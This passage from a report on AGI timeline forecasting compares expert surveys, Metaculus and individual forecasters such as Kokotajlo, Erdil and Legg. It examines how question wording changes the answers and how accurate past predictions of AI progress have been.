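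Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, worried that AI might master every task people turn into a benchmark but fail to transfer those skills to the real world, though he considered this unlikely. John Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then seems dumb after about a month because its weakest abilities slow the work down. He thought this cycle might repeat more times than people expect.

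According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI at Anthropic was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". Most of the current speed-up therefore seems to come from AI helping people with their ideas, and we don't yet know how good AI is at finding a new paradigm.

An automated search could easily discard a new paradigm because it scores badly at first. For example, a search that tried training the weak models of 2019 to reason would have rejected the method. Human researchers make the same mistake, but some are stubborn enough to keep working on an idea through years of poor results, whereas a system that only follows the scores would drop it.

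Cheap AI researchers could retest a thousand failed ideas every time a better model came out, which no human team would do. At about $500,000 each, the cost of Magic's run, a thousand tests would cost $500 million, a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If the missing idea has already been published with a disappointing result, retesting might well find it. Many past breakthroughs, including the transformer, were largely new combinations of existing parts, the kind of discovery Patel expects AI to be best at.

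How quickly AI could find the missing ideas also depends on how long each idea takes to test. Agents can measure sample efficiency in a few hours by training small models on the same limited text. Testing whether an agent can learn on the job takes much longer. If each experiment gives an agent a real job for six months, only twenty can run in sequence in ten years, however fast the AI researchers think. They could also run many experiments at once. Or they could build simulated jobs that last a day, but then someone would have to check that success in the simulation carried over to the real job.

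## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

Anyone predicting when AGI will arrive has to weigh how much AI is speeding up research against the need for experiments that may take months and ideas that nobody has found. Most of the dates people give for a 50% chance of AGI fall between about 2028 and 2050, though one group of researchers gave 2116 in answer to a slightly different question. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions are worded.

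### An expert panel and an open crowd

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed its members between 20 April and 11 May 2026 on when they expected AGI, using a demanding definition that covers price as well as skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

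The panellists gave these years on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by any date is lower. Multiplying the median answers gives 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are rough, because the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 10%, 60% and 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The medians, 80% and 25%, multiply to 20%, but the panellists' own overall chances are 9.5%, 48% and 12.5%, with a median of 12.5%. If the first and third panellists swapped their answers to the second question, that median would be almost 24%.

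The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its members may well give earlier dates now.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question page from 26 February shows a date of April 2033, from about 1,800 forecasters, and its undated copy shows August 2032.

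Metaculus's test requires a single system to pass a long Turing test against determined questioners, assemble a complicated model car, do well on exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews. 80,000 Hours thinks the test is too strict in requiring robotics, which most office work doesn't need, and too lenient in not requiring a system to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea.

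The crowd has also changed its forecasts a great deal. In 2020 its median date was 50 years away. On a separate question about a weaker form of human-like AI, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date about 25 years earlier than the one Metaculus had given in early 2020. In the year to February 2026, the date in the main forecast moved two years later.

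### How the wording moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences. Some estimated when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

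An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents may have given a later date for occupations because that question came after others about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about a job that is hard to automate probably give later dates. This seems likelier than the explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that full automation also requires companies to put the technology to use, because both questions included instructions to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

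The researchers' forecasts about their own job were also inconsistent with their broader ones. 80,000 Hours points out that they gave a 25% chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s, but a median chance of only 5% that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

Forecasts even depend on whether people are asked for a number of years or a probability. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used both versions. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimated how likely the event was within certain numbers of years. Answers to the second version tend to imply later dates.

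Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%, and either figure could be reported as what experts think.

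A date of 2047 or 2116 is therefore a poor guide to what researchers believe about the next ten years. The changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

### Three forecasts from November 2026

Several people who follow AI closely gave new forecasts in November. Patel now expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

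Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two people who disagree about how soon this will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 20% (in his words, "10-20%" over the next three years). His median date for full automation is 2040.

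They differ mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that it can. Even so, Erdil's forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, if the probability rises in a straight line from about 20% at the start of 2029 to 50% in 2040. This estimate is rough because the 20% and 50% figures describe slightly different events, but it is about twice what LEAP's experts seemed to expect by 2039.

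### Kokotajlo's revisions since *AI 2027*

Of these forecasters, Kokotajlo has the best-documented record, but it is easy to misread. In April 2025 he and four others published a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. When he gave later dates that autumn and winter, several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his date for the end of the world.

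Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added to *AI 2027* that 2027 was their mode (the single most likely year) and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives each of the next five years 10% and spreads the other 30% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030 because the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of that year.

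AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his medians up to January 2026. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than this report's. Some early figures are reconstructions from related forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
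| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 |
| November 2026 | before 2029 |

The April 2026 revision shows how much such a date depends on judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by roughly six months at the new rate.

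By August, his median date for replacing the programmers was November 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the same model and much the same data in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of reaching this milestone by June 2027 and a 10% chance of not reaching it by October 2070.

Since August, the three have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their dates are therefore closer to Goertzel's claim about what could happen than to a forecast of what will happen.

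In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues gave individual estimates ranging from 35% to 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report is their biggest single source of evidence, so their new forecasts depend heavily on its estimate of how much of the speed-up AI caused.

### Old predictions

In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1967, Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

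In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years in the future. They suspected that such dates suit forecasters because twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience or a funder, but far enough away that the forecaster will rarely have to answer for a mistake.

If forecasters keep placing AGI the same number of years away, the predicted date moves later as time passes. Someone who says "in twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 has kept the same forecast after being wrong twice. LEAP's median of 2050 is 24 years away, and the survey answer of 2047 was also 24 years away when researchers gave it. That doesn't make either forecast wrong, but the forecasts from Metaculus, Patel and Kokotajlo don't follow this pattern, and readers will be able to check their dates fairly soon.

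Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the best example of someone whose predicted date for AGI hasn't moved later. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he said that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he estimated more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because he gave the 2030s a substantial chance. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

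Some of his reasoning held up well. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by about 2020, and one did in 2022. He also guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to serve as the cortex of an AGI. The transformer, which wasn't among the methods he listed, was introduced in 2017, but people still dispute whether it can fill that role.

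The AI safety researcher Carl Shulman raised a good objection in the comments. If people with similar ability and knowledge would give very different dates, he said, Legg needed to explain why they disagreed before he could be 90% sure. Legg replied that the few people he had asked mostly agreed with him, but admitted that this was probably selection bias. Legg's date could turn out to be right, but that would be only one success, and plenty of other people published dates at the time.

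### Eighteen months of recent forecasts

Recent forecasts allow a better test, because many people answered the same questions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

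Todd's forecasts were bolder than most people's but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. One reason was that progress had sped up in 2024 and the faster trend continued, while Todd had often forecast something between the old trend and the new one.

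The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI solved one 21 months later. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040, which is 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

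Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on employment or national income by now, and it hasn't had any.

### Why a good score doesn't settle the date

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* tests whether people who predicted the benchmarks correctly deserve more trust about AGI, using forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

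| Measure | Score when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts were quite good, except on cybersecurity and revenue. People who expected artificial general intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance.

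This makes sense, because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil had argued that AGI was decades away, largely because he thought benchmarks were a poor measure of how much progress was still needed.

Such results should change anyone's mind only a little. A result multiplies the odds between two views by the ratio of its probabilities under each view. If you start at even odds, and a benchmark result had a 50% chance under an early-AGI view and a 40% chance under a late-AGI view, the odds become 1.25 to 1 in favor of early AGI. Your confidence in early AGI rises from 50% to only about 56%.

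METR's time horizons have the same problem. In the spring, LEAP's experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030, but by September the extrapolation that Naam criticises had put the best models well past that. The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the benchmark. But the horizons on AI companies' own research tasks were far shorter, so people who doubted that high scores would carry over to real work could feel just as vindicated.

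Revenue is harder for sceptics to dismiss, because customers pay for systems that are useful to them. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by December. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

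Still, $100 billion is less than 0.2% of what workers worldwide earn. A tool that makes programmers faster could bring in many times that amount without being able to replace most of them. Rapid revenue growth is evidence that AI is more than a toy, but it doesn't show whether a system will be able to learn a job over several months.

### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders gain money, staff and attention when people believe that AGI is near, which is a reason to discount their dates. But they also see new models months before anyone else does, and Todd's results suggest that their short-term forecasts should be discounted only a little. One of their boldest forecasts will soon be a harder test of their accuracy, because Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

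Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that Anthropic's claim would be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It also predicted that AI might be making research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. If METR is right about Anthropic, that estimate of the speedup was too low.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff may know more about unreleased systems, but people who already think AGI is near are also more likely to take a job building it.

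Open forecasting sites attract people who are already interested in AI, and Epoch AI's 421 forecasters came mainly through one newsletter and its posts on X. LEAP chose its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, which should reduce this bias. News reports probably make it worse, because a changed forecast is more newsworthy than an unchanged one. For example, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, under a headline about experts changing their minds.

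The forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and in 2026 he gave weight to Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions when estimating how fast AI's help with coding was growing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of early automation because progress that year had been disappointing. Metaculus's forecast moved later over much the same period. All these dates moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but these shared shifts are weaker evidence than the same shifts would be among people who had never spoken.

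Forecasters who expect slower progress have raised their estimates, though not by very much. LEAP asked its members in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%, using Metaculus's definition. LEAP's superforecasters, using a different definition, now put it at roughly 40% by 2047.

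A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways since 2022, as they should. The large surveys, by contrast, gave dates around 2060 in 2016 and 2019, then 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Some researchers had even moved the wrong way before that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the combined date from people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 went from 2062 to 2076. The 2019 survey took place the year before GPT-3.

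Since then, AI has solved a problem decades earlier than researchers predicted. The next large survey will probably bring their dates for AGI forward again, so anyone using the old dates today should move them somewhat earlier.
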